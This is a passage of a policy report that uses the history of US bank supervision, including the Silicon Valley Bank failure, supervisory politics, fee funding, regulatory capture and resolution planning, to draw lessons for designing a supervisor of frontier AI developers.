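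The governance findings of May 2022 were correct, but they did not make the bank safer in time. They required better board oversight, which takes months to build, and meanwhile the bank could keep its unhedged bonds. An AI supervisor who finds that a developer's board ignores safety warnings should therefore also look for dangers the board has already allowed to develop. If AI agents have wide access to the company's systems and nobody reviews the alerts, the supervisor should restrict that access immediately and give the company longer to reform its board.

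Supervisors spent months gathering evidence and escalating their concerns about Silicon Valley Bank, while its losses grew and the remedies became more expensive. The bank then failed in two days. A supervisor of AI developers would also be tempted to wait, since a company's models may cause no visible harm until a serious incident. Requiring several offices to agree before every step would make the delay worse. It would be safer to let the examining team impose a short, reversible restriction on its own authority, with senior officials reviewing it within days.

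Fast growth can also leave a firm in the wrong supervisory category. The $100 billion threshold created this problem for Silicon Valley Bank, whose assets roughly doubled while its new supervisory team was still hiring. Managers had forecast the growth, so the Federal Reserve could have started recruiting earlier. Thresholds based on computing power or research spending would create the same problem for AI developers. An AI supervisor could require developers to report their planned training runs and spending, so it can assemble a team before a company crosses the threshold. That team should make its own assessment from the start, without needing extra proof to overturn a rating that examiners gave when the company was smaller.

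## How politics changes the intensity of bank supervision

Silicon Valley Bank failed after several years of lighter supervision. US bank supervision has changed direction four times since the 2008 financial crisis. Congress passed a major law in only two of the four periods, and even then much of the change came from supervisors' own decisions.

| Period | Direction | Main levers | Major new law |
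|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | Tighter | Stress tests, objections to capital plans, an end to optional findings | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 |
| 2017 to 2021 | Looser | Higher size thresholds, less weight for guidance, pressure to gather more proof | The 2018 banking law |
| 2023 and 2024 | Tighter | Lower ratings, firmer escalation | None |
| 2025 and 2026 | Looser | A higher bar for findings and orders, easier ratings, fewer staff | None |

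### From the financial crisis to 2024

Supervisors became stricter before Congress changed the law. In early 2009 they tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession, and in May they told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, required regular stress tests and set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

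The Federal Reserve went further than the Act required. It gave itself the power to reject a capital plan on qualitative grounds, and in 2013 it told examiners to stop issuing non-binding observations (Simpson Thacher, 2025). After that, an examiner who wanted to formally record a weakness had to demand that the bank correct it.

Politicians wanted supervisors to be even tougher. In 2014, after a whistleblower revealed cosy discussions between the New York Fed and Goldman Sachs, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, that supervisors should be cops on the beat. Dudley compared them instead to fire wardens, who put out the fire before asking who started it. Conti-Brown, who retold the exchange at the Brookings book launch, thinks the law allows both views, which leaves the choice to whoever is in charge.

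The 2018 law raised the threshold for the stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep the standards for banks above $100 billion, but the Federal Reserve relaxed many of them. That September the agencies also told examiners not to criticize a bank for "violating" guidance, since guidance is not law. According to Barr's review, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent.

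After the failures of March 2023, Congress held hearings but passed no major banking law. A Senate committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never voted on it. Supervisors used their existing powers to tighten supervision. By early 2024, most of the largest holding companies had unsatisfactory grades, partly because of this tightening, although some of the grades dated from before the failures.

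### New principles and fewer staff

The latest loosening began under Michelle Bowman. In October 2025 the acting heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division sent staff a memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), which the Federal Reserve (2025) published three weeks later. Under the memo, examiners were to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. The memo also brought back observations, which the Federal Reserve had ended in 2013.

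A second memo replaced it in April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Before issuing an MRA or MRIA on safety-and-soundness grounds, examiners must find a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or significant harm that has already happened.
- Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant.
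- If a bank finds a fault itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners should normally record only an observation.
- Examiners should normally accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that a fault is fixed, unless the audit function is weak.
- Banks should report examiners who depart from the principles to senior officials.

The Federal Reserve did not have to go through the public rulemaking process to change its supervisory principles. Its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), issued in September, was the third version in eleven months. The OCC and FDIC made similar changes through a formal rule, which took ten months. Future leaders of those two agencies would have to repeat that process to undo the rule, while a new vice chair at the Federal Reserve could withdraw the principles with another memo.

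In February 2026 the Federal Reserve also began reviewing every open MRA and MRIA about safety and soundness against the principles, and it closes those that do not fit or downgrades them to observations, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. The number of open findings will therefore fall even at banks that have changed nothing.

Bowman also planned to cut the supervision division in Washington from nearly 500 authorized posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reported. The Federal Reserve as a whole planned to shrink by only about 10 per cent, according to a Reuters story carried by Zawya. Most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the cut does not remove 30 per cent of examiners. But Washington staff watch the whole banking system, and analysts there put Silicon Valley Bank on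 a watch list nine months before it failed.

The agencies have also stopped using "reputation risk", the chance that bad publicity will cost a bank money, as a ground for criticism. The OCC told its examiners to drop it in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In October the OCC and FDIC proposed a rule that would make the ban binding. Critics had long complained that examiners used reputation risk to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers, such as gun sellers and cryptocurrency firms. Almost any customer can embarrass a bank, so the concept did little to limit what examiners could object to. Bad publicity can start a run, but examiners can still raise that danger as a liquidity risk. This change therefore probably weakens early warning less than any of the other recent changes.

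### Less paperwork or less warning

Bowman says the new approach is "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it". The Financial Services Forum, the largest banks' trade group, welcomed it in *Forum Welcomes Federal Reserve’s Efforts to Improve Bank Supervision*, saying it would support safety and promote fair treatment of consumers and businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises banks, argues that the Federal Reserve used to extract burdensome settlements over minor errors merely by threatening to call the errors unsafe.

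Michael Barr, who stayed on as a Federal Reserve governor, warned that efforts to loosen supervision would make examiners less able to stop banks from building up too much risk (Fortune, *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines*). He also said that the staff cuts would slow supervisors' response to risks and that the staff had taken nearly a decade to build up (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). Similarly, Warren and four other Democrats wrote in a letter that the OCC and FDIC rule would "silence supervisors" who can warn banks early (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

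The failure of Silicon Valley Bank lends some support to both sides. The Federal Reserve is developing numerical tests of "significant harm", and one is whether a bank would still be well capitalized if it counted its assets at market value. Silicon Valley Bank would have failed that test by September 2022, when its unrealized losses exceeded its capital. Examiners would then have had a plain financial reason to act about six months before the run.

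But the most useful warnings came earlier. Under the new principles, the examiners who criticized the bank's liquidity planning in November 2021 would have had to argue that a bank with record deposits faced a significant probability of significant harm. They might have succeeded, because another planned test covers large cash outflows. Their May 2022 findings about the board would have been much harder to justify.

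The new channel for complaints gives banks some needed protection from unreasonable examiners, but an examiner who expects a bank to complain to headquarters may write a softer finding. According to the Senate Banking Committee, senators have asked Bowman about reports that she pressured examiners or removed them from their roles after bank executives complained to her. If the reports are true, other examiners will have noticed and may soften their own findings.

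The staff cuts may have the longest-lasting effect, because a later vice chair could restore the old standard for findings in a day but would need years to replace 150 experienced people.

### Questions about banks' use of AI

While the agencies were raising the threshold for criticizing banks, they were also asking banks more questions about AI. By June 2026 AI came up in every bank examination, according to a source in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners asked where banks used AI in lending and sanctions checks, whether a tool could access data it was not supposed to, and whether the bank had a "kill switch" and knew who could use it. They also asked how a bank would stop using a supplier that suffered a security breach. Examiners were gathering information at this stage and did not restrict particular uses.

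By October, regulators were asking banks more pointed questions. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

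*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September. The OCC (2026) issued its own guide for examiners on 4 November. OCC staff wrote the guide with AI assistance, and it uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI generally. The OCC tells examiners to judge an AI system by what could happen if it failed and how much freedom it has, and to give less weight to its sophistication. For example, a simple program that can send payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

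An AI supervisor could sensibly adopt that principle. A developer's most capable model may pose little danger in a sealed-off test, while a weaker one with access to the company's security software could do serious harm.

But the guide gives examiners little basis for requiring anything of banks. It covers sixteen areas, from data to internal audit, and describes what controls "could" or "may" include. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year keeping agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf, outside their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

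Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's AI agent can approve payments of up to $1 million and that nobody has tested its kill switch. The agent has worked well for a year. The examiner could record only an observation, which the bank could ignore, unless the bank had broken a law or the examiner could show that serious financial harm was reasonably foreseeable or significantly probable, depending on the agency.

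This gap underlies a request Warren made in October. Citing AI-enabled risks, she asked regulators to drop their new limits on criticism, Law360 reported. In June she had already asked the Treasury what it was doing about AI-enabled cyberattacks, in a letter that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bowman partly answers this concern by saying that banks should also manage material non-financial risks such as cybersecurity, according to Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*. The April principles also let the vice chair change the required probability and severity of harm. The agencies could therefore meet much of Warren's request without a new law, but a later official could reverse the change just as easily.

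Bank examiners are now among the few officials who routinely ask whether a company can stop its AI agents. But they see only the bank's side, and a bank knows only what its AI supplier chooses to tell it. A 1962 law lets the banking agencies examine some companies that perform services for banks, but that power would not extend to how an AI developer trains its models.

### The president's power to remove supervisors

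Congress has traditionally tried to protect regulators from political pressure by allowing the president to dismiss them only for good cause. The Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), writing regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies all count as executive power.

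The ruling directly affects the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration, according to *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026). The president could already dismiss the Comptroller of the Currency after giving the Senate reasons. DLA Piper (2026) also lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the affected agencies. The commission's resident inspectors are another possible model for overseeing AI developers.

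The same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). It held by 5 to 4 that the Federal Reserve's governors can keep their protection from removal, because the country has a long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. A footnote appears to extend the protection to the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers. But the Court added that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

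That footnote makes it risky to put an AI supervisor inside the Federal Reserve to borrow its independence, since training AI models has little to do with interest rates. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* discusses what would happen if Congress gave the Fed such a power anyway. The governors might lose their protection from dismissal for that part of their work. A president who wanted to remove a governor for refusing to cut interest rates could then cite a disagreement over AI as the reason.

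A new AI supervisor would therefore almost certainly have a head whom the president can dismiss at will. The three bills in Congress would place their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss. Even the protection the Wharton professors want for the agency's expert staff may be vulnerable, because the Court left open how far Congress can protect lower officials and civil servants.

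One argument for presidential control of supervisors is democratic accountability. Voters can hold a president responsible for a lax supervisor, and the president can replace that supervisor. But the public rarely sees a supervisor's work, so voters would usually learn that a supervisor was lax only after an accident. Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves, and a president with that view would not keep a supervisor who disagreed for long.

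Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum for decisions, or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that such procedures may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They also need enforcing. Williams (2026) reports in *Warren says NCUA deregulation weakens credit unions* that in June the National Credit Union Administration was moving to roll back 31 rules without the quorum its board would normally need.

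An AI supervisor should require a larger majority only to relax a restriction. If imposing a restriction also required one, a single reluctant member could block an urgent order to stop a dangerous system.

### What a statute could fix

Since Congress can no longer rely on protecting the supervisor's head, it would have to write more of the supervisor's duties into law.

| Duty in law | What it would limit | Cost in flexibility |
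|---|---|---|
| Examine each developer at least every six months, and before any record-breaking training run | A supervisor who stops looking | Staff spend time on well-run developers that they could spend on weak ones |
| Escalate a serious finding that is still open at its deadline, or publish reasons for waiting | Quiet delay | Some orders will be premature, and examiners may avoid writing findings that start the clock |
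| Report yearly to Congress on examinations, open findings and staff | Unnoticed loosening | Little, apart from staff time and the temptation to improve the figures |
| Act on a fixed standard of risk | A higher bar introduced by memo | Congress may choose the wrong standard and be slow to correct it |

Bank law already contains versions of the first three. It requires an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if a bank is small and sound enough. When supporters of lighter supervision wanted more banks to qualify for the longer cycle in 2018, they had to get Congress to raise the size limit from $1 billion to $3 billion, because a memo could not change it. The staffing needed for AI would be manageable. If a dozen people spent nine weeks on each examination, examining five developers twice a year would take about 23 full-time staff.

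A minimum frequency does not guarantee a good examination, though. A court can order an agency to carry out a specific duty by a deadline, but it can't make examiners probe for problems. Examiners visited Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly and still misjudged the risk in its bonds.

If a duty to escalate applied only to matters requiring attention (MRAs), a supervisor could evade it by calling a weakness an observation instead, much as the Federal Reserve is now reclassifying old findings. The statute should therefore tie the duty to facts, such as AI agents running without monitoring, whatever the supervisor calls the finding. Even clear duties can fail when nobody enforces them, as happened with the early-intervention rules that Congress ordered in 2010.

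Reports to Congress are the cheapest protection and probably the best value. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires an inspector general to investigate what supervisors did, which is why an independent account of Silicon Valley Bank exists. An AI statute could require a similar review after any serious incident, without waiting for a company to fail. The yearly report should include how many findings the supervisor downgraded and how often senior officials overruled examiners, because looser supervision would appear in those figures first.

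The standard of risk is the hardest to set in advance. Suppose one fault at a developer has a 50 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and another has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion. The expected damage is $500 million from the first and $2 billion from the second. A supervisor who must show that harm is likely could act on the first fault but not the second. Congress could instead allow action whenever a risk is unacceptable given its probability and severity. Officials would still have to estimate both, and a lenient supervisor could choose low estimates.

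Congress could also control how the supervisor changes its standards. The supervisor could tighten them immediately for up to six months, but would need a public rule to loosen them or make the tightening permanent. Making a rule is slow compared with the pace of AI development, so some unnecessary restrictions would last longer than they should.

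## Who pays for and staffs the supervisor

A supervisor with clear legal duties still needs money and staff who understand the firms it oversees. Whoever provides the money gains some influence. Legislators who vote on the budget every year can cut the funding of a supervisor that annoys them. If the firms pay instead, the supervisor may become reluctant to do anything that could make them leave its supervision.

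### Where the money comes from

Most bank supervisors charge banks for supervision. The OCC collects fees twice a year from every bank it supervises. A bigger bank pays more in total but less per dollar of assets. Weak banks also pay a surcharge because they take up more of the examiners' time. Under the OCC's *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*, the surcharge is 50 per cent for a bank rated 3 and 100 per cent for a bank rated 4 or 5.

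The Federal Reserve pays its supervisors out of its own income, which comes mainly from the bonds it holds. It charges firms with at least $100 billion in assets for the cost of supervising them, but passes that money to the Treasury. The FDIC relies on deposit insurance premiums, which every insured bank pays regardless of who supervises it. So neither agency loses much income if a bank moves to another supervisor, whereas the OCC loses the bank's whole fee.

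| Supervisor | Who pays | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | The banks it supervises, according to their assets | 3,500 staff; about $1.2 billion a year |
| Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve itself, with charges on large firms going to the Treasury | 3,700 supervisory staff |
| FDIC | All insured banks, through premiums | 5,800 staff, including those who handle failed banks |
| European Central Bank | Supervised banks, according to size and risk | More than €600 million a year, besides what national authorities spend |
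| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | The firms it supervises | About 1,500 staff; more than £300 million a year |

The US staff figures come from Hirtle and Kovner's review *Bank Supervision* (2021) and are about five years old. All three American agencies have cut staff or planned cuts since 2025.

### For and against fees

A supervisor funded by fees does not need legislators to approve its budget each year, and it can keep working through a government shutdown. Fees also put the cost of supervision on the firms that make it necessary. The US banking agencies can also set their own pay scales, so they can offer an experienced examiner more than most federal employees earn.

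Fees also seem to bring in more money. *Under pressure* (Coelho and Guerra, 2024) compared bank supervisors in 57 jurisdictions and found that those that charged banks had larger budgets on average, relative to the size of the banking system. Coelho and Guerra think this is because officials often set fees by estimating what supervision will cost, while a supervisor that depends on the government has to compete with other public spending. Countries that care more about supervision may also be more willing to charge for it, so fees may not explain the whole difference.

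The main argument against fees is that the supervisor comes to depend on the firms that pay them. Legislators also lose some control over an agency whose budget they do not vote on each year, although they can still change the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve. A year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

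Funding an agency through fees does not protect it from its own leaders, who can cut them. In September 2025 the OCC cut its general rates by 30 per cent on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22 per cent above that, and kept the lower rates for 2026 (OCC 2025). It will cut them by another 25 per cent in January 2027. Together the cuts lower smaller banks' rates by 47.5 per cent. The OCC says its surplus had outgrown its needs, so supervision may not suffer at first. But a future Comptroller who wanted more examiners might have to raise fees again, and banks would object.

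Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget each year, and the commission recovers nearly all of it from the companies it licenses. A plant owner can't reduce the budget by complaining to the commission, but the commission still has to ask Congress for money.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to charter and supervise thrifts. Fees from those thrifts funded the agency, and as many of them merged, failed or became ordinary banks, it came to rely on a few large thrifts. The largest, Washington Mutual, provided as much as 15 per cent of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008.

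A lender could also choose its supervisor by choosing its charter. Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, owned a national bank supervised by the OCC. In March 2007 it converted the bank into a thrift, which put it under the OTS. Countrywide executives later told the Washington Post that the OTS had presented itself as less antagonistic. The mortgage market collapsed that year, and Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America in 2008.

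At Washington Mutual, examiners found the problems but did not make the bank fix them. A Senate investigation counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS staff had recorded between 2004 and 2008, many in the bank's home lending. Yet the agency rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, until February 2008, and lowered the rating to 4 only a week before the bank failed that September, in the largest bank failure in US history. The OTS also resisted letting FDIC examiners examine the bank more closely. OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent assetwise" in an internal email.

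Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision through the Dodd-Frank Act, and most of its work passed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011. The act also made it much harder for a bank to change its charter while under an enforcement order.

The fees do not fully explain the OTS's failures. Reich and his colleagues also believed in light supervision, and large banks under the OCC and the Federal Reserve got into serious trouble in the same crisis. But the OTS had a clear financial incentive to keep Washington Mutual and attract Countrywide, and its conduct was consistent with that incentive.

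### Whether fees make supervisors lenient

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, tested the idea on a larger set of US banks. To avoid simply comparing large banks with small ones, they used differences in fees that came from how the fee schedules were designed. They concluded that higher fees led to more lenient supervision and more risk-taking.

The rotation of federal and state examiners is weaker evidence about how fees affect supervision. *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), a summary of an early version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, suggested that state supervisors may be lenient because they rely on banks' fees. The later version put more weight on state supervisors' concern for their local economies.

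A supervisor can become lenient even if it does not depend on fees from the banks it oversees. Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell of the Brookings Institution found that formal enforcement by the Federal Reserve had fallen by about half since the pandemic, as Banking Dive reported in July 2026. Enforcement by the OCC, which depends on fees, had declined more slowly. Politics and the condition of the banks also affect these numbers, so they do not show that fees are harmless.

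Banks can also seek influence by lobbying. Thomas Lambert estimated in a research brief for the Cato Institute that lobbying cut a bank's chance of a severe enforcement action by 44.7 per cent. The effect was stronger for national banks lobbying the OCC. Banks that lobbied also took more risk, so they are unlikely to have received fewer penalties simply because they were safer.

### Capture

Capture happens when a supervisor drifts towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees. It need not involve money. Examiners who spend years with the same bankers can come to see problems as the bankers do, and may not want to seem foolish or rude to people they respect.

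In 2009 William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed supervisors and other officials and found that they deferred to the banks, looked for consensus before acting and were afraid to speak up. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

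Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed two years later and worked on its supervisory team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014. On one recording, a senior supervisor described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The team raised the deal with Goldman only mildly, and one colleague worried afterwards that they had been too forceful. Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

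Segarra's recordings cover one team for a few months, and an examiner who is polite in a meeting can still write a tough letter. The recordings are more convincing alongside Beim's report, which described the same habits before Segarra arrived. Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank also found supervisors in San Francisco waiting for consensus.

Bank directors can also have personal ties to regulators. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly one in three US banks had a director who had worked for a bank regulator or advised one. These banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net than other banks. Lim and colleagues think the connections bias supervisors in the banks' favour, and they found less evidence that the two sides deliberately exchange favours.

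*A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) points out that Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, was elected to the board of the San Francisco Fed in 2019. Bankers on these boards do not supervise banks, and there is no evidence that Becker's seat protected his. It still looks bad for a bank's chief executive to sit on the board of the institution that examines it.

### The revolving door

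People often blame capture on the revolving door, the movement of staff between supervisors and banks. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may avoid offending it. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the financial crisis, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a US banking regulator. In times and places where regulators issued more severe orders, more people left for the private sector, and even more joined the regulators. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, fewer of them should have moved to banks when enforcement was strict. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that state supervisors who gave harsher ratings were more likely to leave for private jobs.

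One explanation is that banks in trouble with their supervisor want to hire people who know what the supervisor expects. Lucca and colleagues call this "regulatory schooling". This demand gives examiners a reason to be strict, but also to favour complicated rules that only they understand.

The paper acknowledges its limits. It tracks flows of people across states and years, so it could miss an examiner who went easy on one bank and then took a job there. Hirtle and Kovner consider the wider research mixed and say recent work suggests that capture may not play a large part. They work for the New York Fed, as Lucca did, so they were partly assessing their own profession.

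The clearest finding is that supervisors struggle to keep good people. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and the best-educated staff left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moving between banks and regulators may make talented people even harder to attract. A supervisor with a lifetime ban like Bair's would probably lose many of the people it most needs.

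### Remedies for capture

GAO (2019) credited the OCC with several protections against regulatory capture. The OCC treats capture as an agency-wide risk, moves the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years, has other staff review findings before the bank receives them, and checks examiners' finances for conflicts of interest.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC did not require examiners to record important conversations with bankers, and that its policy was to delete drafts of supervisory documents. If an examiner softened a finding after a telephone call, nobody could later find out when or why. The OCC also had no policy of checking data on conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. GAO made nine recommendations, and the OCC objected, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations*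 (2019).

| Remedy | What we know about its effect |
|---|---|
| Rotating examiners | No good measurement; a new examiner brings a fresh view but has to learn the bank from the beginning |
| A cooling-off period (in the US, one year before a bank's senior examiner can join that bank) | Little; it may discourage recruits |
| Review by colleagues or outsiders | Little; too many reviewers helped to delay action at Silicon Valley Bank |
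| Working away from the bank | Mixed; banks took more risk after supervisors closed nearby offices, though they also lost attention and local knowledge |
| Sharing supervision between agencies | One comparison of countries found fewer bad loans where a central bank and another agency share the job |
| Pay linked to results | Untested |

The last two rows need some explanation. Nicolò Fraccaroli, whose 2019 study Hirtle and Kovner summarise, thinks shared supervision works better because a bank has to win over two agencies instead of one. Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung proposed in an article for the Cato Institute paying examiners bonuses tied to the market value of banks' debt and shares. This would not suit AI supervision, because an examiner paid this way would profit whenever a developer's investors expected faster growth.

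Supervisors have not gathered the basic facts needed to judge these remedies. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for finding out where departing examiners were going to work, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). The agency therefore could not tell whose recent work it should check. The OCC had planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices to reduce capture, but the new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan as impractical in late 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

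The cheapest remedy is for an AI supervisor to keep every draft finding and a note of every important conversation with a developer, so that an inspector general can trace how a finding changed.

### A budget for an AI supervisor

Suppose a supervisor of frontier AI developers employs 150 people at an average cost of $400,000 a year each, including benefits, offices and secure equipment. It would cost $60 million a year, not counting computing power for large tests. That would pay for a team of 20 at each of five developers, with 50 people left for comparisons across developers, legal work and management.

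If fees depend on each company's spending, the largest developer might pay 40 per cent of the total, or $24 million. Two others might pay $12 million each, and the remaining two $6 million each.

For the developer, $24 million is a trivial sum. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The payments stretch over years, but if the full amount were spread evenly over ten, Anthropic would spend $24 million in about four hours.

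The same $24 million pays for 60 of the supervisor's 150 staff. If the developer moved abroad, or restructured so that it fell outside the law, the supervisor would have to find the money elsewhere or dismiss many of those staff. Changing the formula cannot remove this problem, because even if all five developers paid equally, each would provide 20 per cent of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided at the OTS.

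Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners directly. This would stop a developer from withholding payment after a bad report. But the fund would still shrink if the largest contributor left, and five companies could easily agree to press for a smaller fund.

The Federal Reserve's arrangement is safer. Developers would pay the Treasury, and a statute would set the supervisor's budget for several years at a time, regardless of how much the Treasury collected. If the largest developer left, the other four could cover the full $60 million by paying two-thirds more, which they could easily afford. A reserve equal to one year's costs would give Congress time to react to a bigger change. Legislators would have less democratic control over the supervisor from year to year, so they would need good reports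 on how it spent the money.

An AI statute could also copy the OCC's surcharge for poorly rated firms, which need more attention. A developer that normally paid $24 million would pay $36 million if it were rated 3. The surcharge should go to the Treasury as well, because a supervisor that kept the extra $12 million would profit from its own harsh ratings.

### Pay and expertise

AI companies pay far more than any bank supervisor. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A supervisor that paid 150 staff that much would spend $225 million a year. The developers could afford to cover this, but Congress would be unlikely to agree to pay examiners almost four times the president's salary.

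Auditors, security engineers and skilled interviewers could do much of the work, such as checking whether staff reviewed security alerts or whether the board received a warning, without leading AI researchers. The supervisor would also need a smaller group who could tell whether a developer's tests were sound. It could pay this group more than their colleagues, and some would accept less than developers pay to do work they thought important.

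The UK's AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can recruit such people. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which is more than the imagined supervisor would spend. It has hired researchers from leading AI companies with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. But it tests models mainly by agreement with their developers, and it cannot order the developers to change anything.

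The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, which would pay for at most 25 people at $400,000 each. The center is part of the Commerce Department, where all three bills in Congress would put their new regulator. Because the center is so small, the department would have to hire most of the regulator's examiners from outside.

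Many of the best candidates would come from the developers and often own shares in them. Bank shares are easy to sell, but an employee of a private AI company may not be able to sell until the company allows it. The supervisor could bar these recruits from work involving their former employer, or the law could require the company to buy back their shares at an independent valuation.

Rotating examiners and restricting where they can work afterwards are the usual remedies for capture, but they also conflict when there are only five firms. An examiner who moves to a new developer every two years will have examined three of the five within six years. A cooling-off rule that covered all three would leave that examiner only two developers to work for, which might deter people from becoming examiners. A bank examiner barred from one bank can still work for thousands of others.

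It would be better to bar examiners from working for any developer they had examined in the previous two years until a year after they leave, and to pay them during that year. If 15 people left each year and each received $250,000, this would cost $3.75 million, or about 6 per cent of the budget. The supervisor should also publish how many examiners leave and where they go, so that researchers can test whether examiners were gentler with the developers that later hired them.

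## Recovery, resolution and shutdown plans

Some banks fail even under good supervision, so supervisors also require large banks to plan for crises. A recovery plan sets out how a bank's own managers would restore it to health under severe stress. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how to wind down a failed bank or transfer its business without wider damage.

In a recovery plan, managers list warning signs and the steps they could take. For example, they might agree to meet within a day if deposits fall by 10 per cent in a week, and then choose between cutting dividends, selling a subsidiary and issuing shares. They also have to consider how customers will react. Silicon Valley Bank tried to recover by selling bonds and seeking new capital, and its announcement of these steps set off a run on its deposits.

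The OCC has asked the largest national banks for recovery plans since 2016. In 2024 it extended the request to banks with at least $100 billion in assets and told them to test their plans. A year later, under new leadership, it proposed dropping its recovery-planning guidelines.

### What a large bank files

Resolution plans have a firmer legal basis. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest bank holding companies to show how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. The most complex companies file plans every two years and most others every three.

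| Part of the plan | What the bank sets out |
|---|---|
| Critical services | Services that customers could not quickly replace, such as processing payments, and the staff, software and suppliers behind each |
| Legal entities | Which company in the group owns each business, owes each debt and guarantees the debts of the others |
| Triggers | When the parent company must pass money to its subsidiaries, and when its board must file for bankruptcy |
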